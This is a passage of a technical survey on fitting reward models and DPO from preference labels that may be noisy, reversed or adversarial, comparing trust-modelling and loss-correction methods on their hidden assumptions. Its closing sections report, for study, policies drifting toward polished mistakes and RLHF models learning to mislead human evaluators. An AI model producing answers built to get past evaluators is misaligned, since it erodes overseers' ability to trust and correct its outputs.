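Hosseini and colleagues tested the effect of starting values with four simulated annotators, each labeling 256 pairs from a separate set. They compared starting from zero reward with starting from large random rewards, whose gaps were typically about as big as the true ones. The table shows how often the final reward's correlation with the true reward exceeded 0.5 over 200 random seeds.

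| Annotators | Start from zero reward | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the method was initialized at zero, its success depended almost entirely on whether most annotators were reversed. If most were reversed, it failed on every seed, even though the labels contained as much information as when most were not.

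The results for the random start are harder to explain, because success rates were lower when most annotators were reliable and higher when most were reversed. Hosseini and colleagues argue that training locks in whatever direction the random rewards happen to have, but that would suggest rates near 50% for all three groups. With initial gaps about four times as large, the success rate fell to 0% for the first group and rose to 81.5% for the third. Large random starts therefore seem to work against the majority, which the argument about chance doesn't explain. With initial gaps up to about a third of the size in the table, however, the method succeeded on at least 92% of seeds in every group where reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones.

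They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, guessing and reversed annotators, with 100 seeds each. In the 30 mixtures where reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones, a zero start found the right direction about 99% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the large random start. With a zero start, results were near chance when the two groups were equal in size, and the learned reward was reversed when reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Guessing annotators made little difference except when the two groups were nearly equal in size.

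Another test replaced the fully reversed annotator with one who reversed only some of their choices and was otherwise reliable. CrowdBT's formula describes this annotator exactly. The estimated trust was about zero when the annotator reversed half of their choices and slightly positive when they reversed a quarter, which makes sense because J is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The robot-control experiments used four standard simulated tasks. Three of the tasks had four annotators who each labeled different pairs, and one of the four either reversed their labels or guessed. Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust-PBRL with three other methods. PEBBLE, which TriTrust-PBRL extends, weights all annotators equally, while RIME and MCP are designed to resist individual bad labels.

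With one annotator who reversed labels, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. RIME succeeded about half as often, PEBBLE and MCP almost never succeeded, and a robot trained on the true reward succeeded every time. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the best of the other three methods scored about 570. The advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator guessed instead. The comparison somewhat favors TriTrust-PBRL, because RIME and MCP don't use annotator identities and weren't designed for annotators who consistently reverse their labels.

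A reversed annotator can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with two reliable annotators, two who guessed and one reversed, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. When the reversed annotator guessed instead, the robot scored 263. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

The same task allows a direct comparison of the two families of model. With the first of those mixtures, TriTrust-PBRL reached a score of about 950, while a version using CrowdBT's formula with the same reward network leveled off around 850 and dropped to about 700 near the end. Both formulas can represent the simulated annotators exactly, so the difference probably comes from how well training works.

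All of these tests used simulated annotators who shared one reward, so a reversed annotator was always mistaken or malicious. With real annotators, negative trust could also mean that someone has different values.

### BoRaEM and its hidden starting assumption

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the signed-trust model with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. To make the calculations easier, it temporarily replaces each comparison's logistic term with a parabola. Let d be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The algorithm works as follows:

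1. For each comparison, calculate κ = tanh(αd/2) / (2αd), which sets the curvature of the parabola. κ is 1/4 when αd is 0 and smaller otherwise.
2. Keep the trusts fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards.
3. Keep the rewards fixed and set each annotator's trust to Σd / (2Σκd²), summing over that annotator's comparisons.
4. Alternate steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then return to step 1.

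Suppose an annotator has labeled ten pairs, each with a current reward gap of 1, and agrees with the current rewards on seven. Then Σd is 7 − 3 = 4, and with κ = 1/4 the new trust is 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8. An annotator who agreed on only three pairs would get −0.8. The software also uses a prior that pulls trusts towards zero, which would shrink these values to 0.57 and −0.57.

Shejole and colleagues show that no round of EM worsens the fit, and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the likelihood, which need not be the best solution. They also prove that the solution to each round's simplified problem is close to the best one, but only under narrow conditions. The rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even an annotator with a trust of 1 would pick the better response at most 55% of the time. The proof also requires many more comparisons than the number of annotators multiplied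 by the number of items, but no annotator's comparisons may form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. This limits each annotator to fewer distinct pairs than there are items. It is hard to see how a real dataset could meet both requirements.

According to the paper, rescaling the rewards and trusts together leaves the likelihood unchanged, and a factor of −1 gives global reversal, in which every reward and trust changes sign. BoRaEM removes the scale ambiguity by fixing the rewards' average at zero and their typical size at 1, but both constraints still hold if every reward changes sign. The prior doesn't determine the sign either, because it is centered on zero and gives trusts of −0.8 and 0.8 the same density.

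That leaves the starting values. BoRaEM starts with all rewards at zero and every trust at 0.8, which Shejole and colleagues call a "neutral reliability assumption". It is neutral between annotators but not between the two solutions. The first reward update counts each item's wins and losses with equal positive weights, so it is a majority vote like TriTrust-PBRL's first step. (The published pseudocode updates the trusts first. With all rewards at zero, that order would set every trust to zero permanently, so the software presumably updates the rewards first.)

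Starting all trusts at −β instead of β reverses the sign of every reward in the first update, and of every later estimate. The likelihood stays the same, but an accuracy of 79% should become 21%. An appendix nevertheless reports identical performance from both starting points and attributes this to the symmetry of the likelihood. Identical accuracies would require an extra step that corrects the sign, and the paper doesn't describe one.

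In their simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew trusts uniformly between −1 and 1, so reversed and reliable annotators were equally common on average. A positive start should get the direction right for only about half of such crowds. Yet they report consistently high performance for BoRaEM and the other reliability models when there were enough comparisons. Either the simulated crowds happened to be more reliable than reversed overall, or something other than the positive start determined the direction.

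Modeling reliability helped only slightly on real data. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people looked older, and the researchers checked the resulting rankings against the people's actual ages. The second dataset contains a version of the reading-difficulty judgements that Bugakova and colleagues used to test factorBT. The table gives the share of item pairs ranked correctly.

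| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, equal weights | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Jin and colleagues' signed-trust model | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, BoRaEM improves on equal weighting by 0.20 percentage points. One likely reason the gain is so small is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on gold pairs with large age differences, leaving few unreliable ones to correct for. BoRaEM is hardly more accurate than the older signed-trust method, which fits the same formula, but it takes 7 seconds instead of 83.

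The gains were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to FaceAge. One test used spammers who guessed, one used spammers who always chose the same side, one used spammers who gave reversed answers, and a fourth mixed all three kinds. The signed-trust methods held up best, followed by CrowdBT and factorBT, while ordinary Bradley-Terry got much worse. Spammers never made up more than 44% of the workers, so the tests show that the methods can cope with a large unreliable minority but don't test the majority assumption.

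Modeling reliability can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce. In simulations with no reversed annotators and few comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM, CrowdBT or the older signed-trust method because it had fewer parameters to estimate. The smallest of these datasets had 2,000 comparisons from 500 workers, or four each. The same problem could affect preference datasets in which many people each contribute only a few labels.

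### When the share of adversaries is unknown

Without annotator identities, developers can't learn whose labels to reverse, but they may still be able to estimate how many are reversed. In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) study how to find the best K of n items from a crowd's answers when a share η of the answers follows the Bradley-Terry model and the rest follows the same model with the preferences reversed. This is the flip-rate model again, with J = 2η − 1.

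If η is known, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to

n · log n / (J² · D²)

where D measures the gap between the last item that belongs in the top K and the first that doesn't. Suh and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from a constant factor. If η is unknown, their method needs a number of comparisons proportional to at most

n · (log n)² / (J⁴ · D⁴)

If the reversed share rises from 20% to 35%, J falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The required number of comparisons then rises fourfold if η is known, and the bound for unknown η rises sixteenfold. These results do not establish whether a better method could avoid the extra increase.

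The method for unknown η first estimates the share of reversed answers from patterns across pairs. Two answers from the same population tend to be both faithful or both reversed, and this correlation contains information about η. The formulas assume that the first answers to all the pairs come from one population, the second answers from one population, and so on. The data must therefore show which answers come from the same population, but not who gave them. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair lacks this grouping.

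Suh and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that η is above one half, because a smaller η is equivalent to a larger one with every answer reversed. This is true when η is known, because the analyst then knows whether to reverse the answers. When η is unknown, η and 1 − η produce the same patterns across pairs if the two populations are swapped. The analyst could then learn from the data that the populations are split 80–20, but not which one is faithful. Assuming that η exceeds one half therefore amounts to assuming that the faithful population is the larger one.

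## Training losses that assume a noise rate

Many preference datasets have neither repeated labels nor annotator identities. Developers who use them can still pick a flip rate ε, assume it holds for every label, and change the training loss to account for it. Two common losses of this kind, label smoothing and a corrected loss, look alike but have opposite effects on the fitted rewards.

### Smoothing shrinks reward gaps and correction widens them

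Let d be the reward of the response marked as better minus the reward of the other one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a label is ℓ(d) = −log σ(d), and the loss for the same label reversed is ℓ(−d). Label smoothing mixes the two:

(1 − ε) · ℓ(d) + ε · ℓ(−d)

The corrected loss subtracts the second term and divides by J:

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(d) − ε · ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

The correction comes from research on noisy labels in classification. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats τ · log(π/π_ref) as a response's reward. They call the result robust DPO. The same loss can also train a separate reward model.

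With ε = 0.2, label smoothing gives the recorded label a weight of 0.8 and its reverse 0.2. The corrected loss gives them weights of 1.33 and −0.33. The negative weight makes the loss unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. To see this, suppose the annotator's intended choice has loss ℓ(d). With probability 1 − ε the label survives, and with probability ε the two terms trade places. The average is

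[(1 − ε)² · ℓ(d) − ε(1 − ε) · ℓ(−d) + ε(1 − ε) · ℓ(−d) − ε² · ℓ(d)] / (1 − 2ε)

The middle terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which leaves ℓ(d). The true label is again the choice the annotator meant to record, not the higher-reward response.

If 74% of the labels on a pair favor A and the flip rate is 20%, annotators must have meant to choose A 90% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The table shows the result each loss gives for these labels.

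| Loss | Fitted probability that A wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 64.4% | 0.59 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.2 | 90% | 2.20 |

The opposite effects follow from the identity ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d. Label smoothing equals ℓ(d) + εd, which penalizes large gaps, while the corrected loss equals ℓ(d) − εd/(1 − 2ε), which rewards them. The two losses are easy to confuse. For example, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the robust DPO loss with a plus sign and no denominator, which is the formula for label smoothing.

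This kind of noise also has an exact loss, −log[(1 − ε) · σ(d) + ε · σ(−d)]. Chowdhury and colleagues derive label smoothing as an upper bound on it, but the bound has its minimum at a different value of d. On the pair above, the exact loss gives 90%, like the corrected one. With the right ε, minimizing the exact loss is ordinary maximum likelihood, which finds the correct gap given enough data. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the loss is biased because its average differs from the clean loss, but this difference doesn't make its estimates wrong.

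### Requiring ε to be below one half

If we replace ε with 1 − ε in the corrected loss, it becomes

[ε · ℓ(d) − (1 − ε) · ℓ(−d)] / (2ε − 1) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(−d) − ε · ℓ(d)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the original loss applied to reversed labels. Training with ε = 0.8 is therefore the same as reversing every label and training with ε = 0.2. The proof of unbiasedness holds for either value, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

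Chowdhury and colleagues require the flip rate ε to be below one half, which assumes that every pair's label is more likely to be right than wrong. They note that a flipped label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction under their loss than under the ordinary one. The average push is in the right direction only because they assume that flipped labels are a minority.

Even with the right sign, robust DPO needs more comparisons with noisy labels than DPO needs with clean ones. By their analysis, it needs about 1/J² times as many, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

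### What a wrong flip rate does

For a single pair, the corrected loss fits the probability

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

where p is the share of labels for A. This is above one half whenever p is, so any guess below one half preserves which response wins. Only the margin changes. With p = 0.74, a guess of 0.1 gives 0.8 and a guess of 0.2 gives 0.9.

A guess of 0.3 gives 1.1, which is not a probability. If 30% of labels were flipped, B would get 30% of the labels even if everyone meant to choose A, but it got only 26%. The corrected loss then has no minimum, because once the gap is large, each further unit of gap lowers the average loss by about 0.1.

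With one label per pair, p is 0 or 1, so any positive ε is too large for the pair on its own. The loss can still have a minimum because pairs share the reward model's parameters. For a model with one weight per text feature, the loss has a minimum if every set of weights contradicts more than a share ε of the labels, counting each label in proportion to its reward gap. A network that can memorize its training labels can fit them all, so the loss has no minimum for any positive ε. Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data, which keeps the gaps finite but makes their size depend on when they stop.

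Because parameters are shared, a wrong ε can also change which response ranks first. Suppose A beats C in 75% of labels, B beats D in 65%, D beats C in 65%, and nobody compares A with B. With ε = 0, A is 1.10 above C and B is 1.24 above C, so B ranks first. With ε = 0.2, the gaps are 2.40 and 2.20, so A ranks first. The correction increases large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so one large gap can come to exceed the sum of two smaller ones.

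For small gaps, the correction mostly multiplies every reward by 1/J. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation that estimated the weights of a linear reward from labels with 10% to 40% random flips. The ordinary and corrected losses had the same average error in the direction of the weights, 0.383 radians. The correction improved only the size of the weights, which lowered the overall relative error from 0.632 to 0.406. When no labels were flipped, methods that assumed a positive flip rate did worse than the ordinary loss. Robust DPO's error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for the ordinary loss.

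### Tests on language models

The table compares the three losses in several experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the first three. In the film review tests, they trained GPT-2 to write positive reviews, used a sentiment classifier to supply the true reward, and flipped 40% of the training labels. Luo and colleagues ran the fourth. They gave both noise-aware methods the true rate of added flips and measured win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The last two rows come from *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which added no flips.

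| Test | Flips added | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with DPO, mean reward | 40% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews with a separate reward model, mean reward | 40% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, improvement in win rate | None | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |
| UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-1.5B, win rate | 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| UltraFeedback prompts with Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | None | 28.5% | 29.7% | 28.1% |
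| UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | None | 40.8% | 41.3% | 37.3% |

The corrected loss did best of the three whenever researchers flipped labels themselves, though in Luo and colleagues' test it recovered only about a third of the performance lost to the flips. Without added flips, it did best on HH-RLHF but worse than ordinary DPO in both of Cao and colleagues' tests.

Some of these differences may have little to do with noise. In DPO, larger reward gaps move the policy further from π_ref, as does a smaller τ, while label smoothing keeps the policy closer. Luo and colleagues used one value of τ for all their language-model runs, so their test can't separate the benefit of correcting for flips from the benefit of moving the policy further. A better comparison would tune τ separately for each loss.

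No experiment in the table adds flips to more than half the labels, so none tests the assumption about direction.

### Choosing ε on noisy validation data

Outside such experiments, developers don't know the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Cao and colleagues cite work suggesting that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. For the pair with 74% of labels favoring A, a flip rate of 5% implies a true preference of 77%, and 20% implies 90%. A rate of 40% is impossible because the implied preference would exceed 100%.

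Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. On HH-RLHF they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and kept 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons. But the held-out comparisons come from the same dataset, and their noise level is also unknown.

Noisy validation labels can still rank models correctly if J is positive. At a flip rate of 20%, a model that predicts 80% of the intended choices will match 68% of the labels, and a better model will match more. At a flip rate of 80%, the same model would match only 32%, and a developer selecting by accuracy would prefer a model that made the opposite predictions. Accuracy is also of little use for choosing ε, because it depends only on which response the model ranks higher, and models trained with different values of ε below one half mostly rank the responses the same way.

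Choosing ε by comparing losses instead of accuracies doesn't necessarily help. The ordinary loss on noisy labels is lowest when the model predicts the noisy frequencies, which favors ε = 0. Choosing the lowest corrected loss would favor overestimating the noise. On the pair above, its lowest average value is 0.57 with ε = 0, 0.50 with ε = 0.1 and 0.33 with ε = 0.2. The exact loss, which Okabe and colleagues used for their crystal experts, is a sound basis for comparing values of ε if the logistic curve is right and ε is below one half.

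### Why a flagged label is not a measured error

Another approach is to train a classifier on the labels and count the labels that disagree with its confident predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Cleanlab, a software package for finding label errors.

| Dataset | Original labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
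| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score from a language model, 1 to 10 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Comparisons | 39.0% |
| SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments | Comparisons | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these "estimated noise ratios", though according to a note, the flagged samples only potentially contain noise. A flag means that the classifier's prediction differs from the label, and the prediction may be wrong. If the classifier couldn't predict the labels at all, its predictions would differ from about half of them, which is close to the figure for SHP.

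The format of the data may explain much of the difference between datasets. Pan and colleagues' models judge one response at a time, but the two datasets with high rates consist of comparisons. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training split, so they apparently turned each pair into one response labeled good and one labeled bad. A good answer that lost to a better one is then labeled bad, and a classifier that never sees the better answer cannot predict that label.

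Even in a proper comparison, honest choices can look like errors, because annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model sometimes choose the lower-reward response. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even someone who knows the true rewards will misjudge whether it was flipped with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap), where gap is the difference in reward between the two responses. That probability is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3.

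Flags can't reveal a reversed dataset either. A classifier trained on mostly reversed labels would flag the correct ones.

### Discarding labels with optimal transport

Pan and colleagues use the flagged share to decide how many labels their method, SelectiveRM, should ignore. The method draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. It works as follows:

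1. Convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a fixed language model.
2. Calculate the cost of matching each label to each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is high if the two texts are very different or if the label and the prediction disagree.
3. Find the cheapest set of matches that covers only a share κ of the data, where κ is 1 minus the estimated noise rate.
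4. Train the reward model on those matches, then repeat from step 2 with its new predictions.

SelectiveRM tends to leave out labels that contradict the predictions for similar texts, because matching them incurs a large penalty. Its loss has no single flip rate, but it still needs an estimate of the total noise.

The main test used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues turned each rating into a yes-or-no label and flipped 20% of the training labels but none of the test labels. They trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model and compared SelectiveRM with ordinary training and 15 other methods for noisy labels. The table gives the mean squared error on the test labels.

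| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best of the 15 other methods | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM matching all labels | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM is much better than ordinary training but only slightly better than the strongest alternative. Leaving labels out accounts for part of the gain, especially on UltraFeedback. The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models, then had another model judge the safety of the language models' responses to attempts to elicit harmful content. Compared with ordinary reward training, SelectiveRM raised the share of safe responses by 1 to 5 percentage points across three benchmarks.

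The tests use individual ratings, so they don't show how well the method works on comparisons. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes clean labels are more consistent across similar texts than noisy labels are, and that systematic errors could break this assumption. If most labels were reversed, the reversed labels would be more consistent, and SelectiveRM would discard the correct ones.

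### Estimating the rate during training

RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' method, estimates reliability while it trains the language model. It uses CrowdBT's formula, in which η is an annotator's probability of reporting the intended choice, and fits it with a version of EM:

1. For each label, calculate the probability w that it is correct: w = η · σ(d) / [η · σ(d) + (1 − η) · σ(−d)].
2. Update the language model with the loss w · ℓ(d) + (1 − w) · ℓ(−d).
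3. Move each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels.

Step 2 is label smoothing with a separate rate, 1 − w, for each label, and these rates change as the model learns. Suppose η stays at 0.8 and each update runs to completion on the pair with 74% of labels for A. After the first round, the model gives A a 64.4% chance of winning, the same as under ordinary smoothing with a fixed rate. The second round raises this to 73.1%, and later rounds approach the correct 90%.

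DPO starts with the policy equal to π_ref, so d is 0 for every pair and w equals the starting value of η for every label. The first update follows the labels if that value is above one half and reverses them if it is below. Cao and colleagues start η between 0.5 and 1, and use 0.9 in their main experiments.

Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to its true value from any starting value between 0 and 1, provided that the model already predicts the true preference probabilities. Such a model can already identify the better response, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can learn this from noisy labels. If every reward were reversed, η would converge to 1 minus its true value. They acknowledge that RE-PO might fail if the initial language model is badly misaligned.

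The RE-PO experiments used two language models and four training losses, including DPO. The datasets don't identify annotators, so all the labels were treated as coming from one annotator. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight combinations, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and it beat label smoothing in six of them. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B with DPO, came with η starting at 0.9. When η started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was about 31%. All four starting values are above one half, so this test doesn't cover reversed labels.

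When trained on MultiPref with a separate η for each annotator, RE-PO also improved on DPO by 3.0 points for Mistral-7B and 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. Most of the estimated η's were close to 1, with a tail of lower values. The Dawid-Skene analysis of the same dataset implied an average accuracy of only about 73%. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because RE-PO can attribute disagreement on close pairs to the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model, while Dawid-Skene counts it as error.

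Cao and colleagues also checked the estimates of η by treating GPT-4o's labels as correct and adding known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset. The estimates closely tracked the true values for one simulated annotator and for two.

Newer methods estimate the reliability of each label separately, which also accounts for flip rates that vary by pair, a concern that *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) raises. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the policy's reward gap to judge whether a label is clean, flipped or a tie. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, gives each label a weight from 1 (trusted) to 0 (reversed). In their test with 10% to 30% added flips, both methods had win rates of 53% to 55% against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, far above those of the corrected loss.

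These win rates don't show that the methods found the flipped labels. PLC-DPO put no more corrective weight on flipped pairs than on the others, and both methods beat ordinary DPO even without added flips. RW-DPO was more selective, but it lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones.

Luo and colleagues write that their objective stays the same if every label is reversed and every weight w becomes 1 − w, and that starting from an ordinary DPO fit selects the solution in which the labels are trusted. Strictly, only the likelihood has this symmetry. The objective's penalty is zero for a trusted label and positive for a reversed one, so it favors solutions that reverse few labels. RW-DPO's penalty and starting point therefore both build in the assumption that most labels are right.

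## Errors that annotators share on the same pairs

Even when most labels in a dataset are right, the wrong ones may be concentrated on the same pairs, because what misleads one annotator often misleads others. Average accuracy above 50% is then enough to choose between a reward model and the same model with every preference reversed, but not to ensure that every learned preference is correct. That requires either annotators who are right more often than wrong on each pair or a reward model too simple to learn their errors.

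### An average accuracy of 70%

Suppose every pair sets a correct answer to a factual question against a mistaken one, and the true label names the correct answer. In 80% of pairs the mistake is plain, and annotators choose correctly 85% of the time. In the other 20% the mistake is polished (longer, more confident and better formatted), and they choose correctly only 10% of the time. Their average accuracy is

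0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70

The average J is 0.4, so keeping all the labels is better than reversing them all. But J is 0.7 on the plain pairs and −0.8 on the polished ones, so neither choice works for both groups.

Collecting more labels makes the majority vote less accurate on the polished pairs. The table shows how often the vote is right, with a column for pairs on which annotators are merely less accurate.

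| Labels per pair | Plain mistakes (85% accuracy) | Polished mistakes (10% accuracy) | All pairs in the example | Pairs with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 2.8% | 75.7% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 0.9% | 78.0% | 68.3% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 80.0% | 84.6% |

On pairs that annotators label with 60% accuracy, extra labels help slowly. On pairs where accuracy is below 50%, extra labels only make the wrong answer look more certain. Overall accuracy rises and levels off near 80%.

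### Agreement measures the direction annotators lean

Two annotators in this example agree on 76% of pairs, so c, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, is 0.52. The agreement formula and the three-annotator formula both turn this into an accuracy of 86%, but the true accuracy is 70%. The formulas measure how consistently annotators choose the same response in each pair, whether or not it is the correct one. Annotators choose the correct response 85% of the time on plain pairs and the wrong one 90% of the time on polished pairs, which averages 86% across all pairs.

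The formulas fail because the errors are not conditionally independent. An annotator is wrong on 30% of pairs overall. But if one annotator is wrong, the pair is probably a polished one, and the chance that a second annotator is also wrong rises to 60%.

A fourth annotator makes it possible to check whether everyone has the same accuracy on every pair. If so, the average product of the four labels (coded as +1 and −1) would be c², or 0.270. In the example it is 0.274. That difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 140,000 pairs with four labels each, and MultiPref has about 10,000.

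Even a successful check would show only that J varies between pairs. Annotators who were right 85% of the time on four fifths of pairs and 90% of the time on the rest would produce the same label patterns, and their true accuracy would be 86%. Global reversal leaves two explanations of a dataset, but if accuracy can take any value on any pair, each pair can be reversed separately, so ten unconnected pairs have 2^10, or 1,024, explanations.

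Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) evaluated such checks in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to make the same errors on sick people, and fitted a model that assumed independence to 504,000 datasets. Standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of cases. A common plot for identifying the correlated tests flagged the correct two 12% of the time and the other two 65% of the time. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests, by a median of 9 percentage points and sometimes by 40.

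Statisticians can add the dependence to the model if they know which tests share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that this removed much of the bias, though results varied, in the second simulation study of *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. When they instead estimated the dependence from the data, the model did reasonably well if the dependence occurred only among sick people, but often failed to converge when the pattern was complex. Preference labels are likely to be the complex case, because polished mistakes can fool every annotator at once, whether the better response is A or B.

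### What the reward model learns

A reward model that can tell the three kinds of answer apart will fit these labels perfectly. Rewards of 0 for a plain mistake, 1.73 for a correct answer and 3.93 for a polished mistake reproduce the 85% and the 10%, so nothing in the fit looks wrong.

A simpler model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of mistake can do better. It can fit only the average across them, so it scores correct answers 0.85 above mistaken ones and ranks every pair correctly. However, if polished mistakes made up more than 47% of the pairs, average accuracy would fall below one half and the model would rank every pair incorrectly. The advantage also depends on the model being unable to detect polish, and a reward model built on a language model can easily detect length, confidence and formatting.

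Choosing a model by its accuracy on held-out labels selects the wrong one here. The flexible model predicts 86% of those labels and the simple model predicts only 70%, even though the simple model is always right about the true preferences.

This matters for a standard justification of reward modeling. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to recover the order of the true rewards, a property they call order consistency. The true order is unobservable, so they propose maximizing agreement with the annotators. To connect this agreement to the true order, they assume that a label is correct with probability ξ(Δ), which is at least one half and rises with Δ, the size of the reward gap.

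Under their theorem, a model that agrees closely enough with the labels will also mostly agree with the true order. The requirements are strict. If annotators are more than 97.3% accurate at every gap, for instance, and the model matches 99.75% of their labels, the theorem guarantees that the model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly. No model can match more than 86% of the labels in the example, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

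The assumption about ξ is not enough if it only constrains average accuracy at each reward gap. If plain and polished mistakes are equally bad, all the pairs in the example have the same gap, and average accuracy at that gap is 70%, which is above one half. Maximizing agreement still selects the model that ranks a fifth of the pairs wrongly, because polish also affects accuracy. A condition on the average guarantees that individual pairs meet it only if accuracy depends on nothing but the gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

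### Training a policy towards the errors

A reward model that misranks 20% of pairs may do much more damage than you would expect from that error rate, because training changes which answers the policy gives. Suppose π_ref answers correctly 60% of the time, makes a plain mistake 35% of the time and a polished one 5% of the time. The table shows how the policy trained on the rewards above changes as τ, the penalty on moving away from π_ref, gets smaller.

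| Policy | Correct | Plain mistake | Polished mistake | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.24 |
| τ = 2 | 67% | 16% | 17% | 1.82 |
| τ = 1 | 54% | 6% | 40% | 2.53 |
| τ = 0.5 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 3.64 |

Light training helps, since it mostly removes plain mistakes. Heavier training replaces correct answers with polished mistakes, while the learned reward keeps rising.

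*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a general formula for this kind of drift. As 1/τ grows, the share of any group of answers changes at a proportional rate equal to the group's average learned reward minus the overall average. Polished mistakes have the highest learned reward, so their share keeps rising. By this formula, the drift depends on the kind of bias, although Gaikwad argues that a biased reward produces it in general. If annotators tended to underrate the same answers, training would move the policy away from those answers, and it would lose whatever was good about them.

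In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a case like the polished pairs taken alone. They used questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training and 1.8% afterwards. Although a quarter of its training labels were right, it learned to choose the majority's answer almost every time. When the labels were evenly split, it chose the sound answer 47.9% of the time after training.

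*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect from an earlier experiment with real evaluators, who had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but evaluators approved more of its wrong answers. Their false positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. These increases don't establish that evaluators were wrong more often than right on any set of pairs, but they do suggest that training can produce answers whose errors are harder to catch than those in the original data.

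### Evidence from human choices

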